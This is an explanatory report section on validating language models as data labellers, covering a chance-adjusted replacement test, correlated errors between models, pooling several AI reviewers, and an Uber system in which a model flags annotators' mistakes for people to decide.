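The original test requires the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their program repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how agreement changes. The model passes if agreement falls by no more than a set amount, after allowing for chance:

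permitted fall = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among people)

If people agree at 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, the permitted fall is 0.01. If they agree at 0.30, it is 0.07.

The researchers tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and two versions of GPT-5.6, on up to 20 datasets each. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95, though trying several prompts on the same items also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Every model tested on restaurant reviews passed, and none passed on persuasion or loneliness.

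One set of photographs came with separate correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt produced labels at least as accurate as people's, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

This test provides the strongest evidence for letting a model replace people on a particular task, but it still depends on human labels. If three people each label about 100 items, the project needs about 300 labels. The test can then save people from labelling the rest of the corpus.

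The test also cannot detect errors that the model shares with the people it is compared with. When people hardly agree, even random labels may pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. A pass can hide differences between groups. Four models passed on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, but three of them failed when the researchers used only the labels from Latinx annotators.

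### When models make the same mistakes

Without human labels, a project might have a second model label the same items and accept every label on which the two agree. Suppose each model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels wrong. The table shows what happens if their errors are independent, and if both get the same 60 items wrong.

| | Independent errors | 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
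| One right, one wrong | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Agreement | 82% | 92% |
| Errors among agreed labels | 1.2% | 6.5% |

Agreement is ten points higher in the second case, where the models share more errors, but the agreed labels are more than five times as likely to be wrong. People who read every item on which the models disagreed would find 90 of the first model's 100 errors in the first case and only 40 in the second.

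Different models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote can't identify which one.

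A checking model from a different company may still repeat the labelling model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have disclosed no connection between the models. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so agreement between better models may not be stronger evidence that a label is correct.

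Shared errors would also make the second pass on the million-item corpus less effective. In HALLMARK, the majority vote got about a third of the mislabelled real papers right. If the second model removed only that share of the false flags, precision would rise from 24% to 31%, instead of to 75%.

### Pooling what several models find

Language models do not all miss the same errors, so pooling their findings can catch more of them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to language models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the gain came from using different systems.

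All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission.

Litvak did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5's best run produced 512 comments, and the 11 systems in the main comparison produced 3,641, including duplicates. Some comments that matched no planted error may have described real flaws in the original papers, and others may have been false alarms. Pooling keeps all of these, so somebody still has to decide which ones are right. A language model judged which comments matched the planted errors, and a person only spot-checked its decisions. Nobody knows whether the planted errors resemble those in ordinary papers.

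### A good result on a different dataset

A project may want to use a model because it agreed with people on a public test. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, used GPT-5 mini to label which answers from other models contained false statements. To check the labels, they ran the model on TruthfulQA, a test with human labels, and it matched them on 95.3% of 1,853 answers.

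The researchers started with 2,000 answers and discarded the 147 that GPT-5 mini first labelled false and then labelled true on a second look. Agreement on the full set would have been between 88% and 96%, depending on how many of those first labels were right.

Fujikawa and Sato say that the 95.3% does not establish how accurate their labels are for LongFact, a set of long answers on many subjects. LongFact has no reference answers, so GPT-5 mini had to rely on what it had learned in training. Its error rate also appears to differ between TruthfulQA and LongFact. It wrongly flagged 8.5% of the correct TruthfulQA answers as false. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 80 of the 981 answers in one LongFact set, but it flagged only 35 in total.

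The second check also gave a misleading signal of label quality. On SQuAD, a set of short questions with reference answers, the first check used the reference answer and the second did not. Fujikawa and Sato discarded 18% to 25% of the answers there because the two checks conflicted. On LongFact they discarded only 1% to 7%, but the labels were not necessarily better, since both checks relied on the same knowledge and were likely to repeat the same mistakes.

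Models have more difficulty when the label requires expert judgement. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model matched the experts' label 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A model's success at checking facts or proofs is therefore poor evidence that it can replace an expert on questions like these.

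### People label and a model checks

Some projects use language models to check human annotators' work. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that does this while the annotators are still working. A language model first splits the written guidelines into separate rules. A program or another model then checks the work against each rule and shows the annotator any problems, typically within 2.3 seconds.

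The researchers tested the system on artificial conversations, each containing one planted violation.

| Type of rule | Example | Checked by | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Each message has 20 to 150 words | A program | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple | The first message includes a greeting | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Subjective | The tone is professional | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.40 | 0.88 |

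For subjective rules, three in five flags were wrong. Experts also often disagree on some of the disputed cases. Uber therefore shows the flags as suggestions that annotators can dismiss.

During a month of real use, annotators fixed 82% of the errors the system flagged and dismissed the other 18% as false positives. The model flagged possible mistakes while they were still easy to correct, and people made the final decision on each one. Malreddy and colleagues caution that the annotators were also gaining experience and that Uber was improving the software at the same time, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the checks.

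The 82% is also the share of flags that annotators accepted, which may be higher than the share that were correct. On the artificial conversations, only 62% to 67% of the flags were correct, depending on the simulated annotator's skill. Real work may have contained more mistakes that were easy to check, or annotators may have accepted some false flags because changing the text was easier than disputing them. An expert could distinguish between these explanations by checking a random sample of accepted flags.
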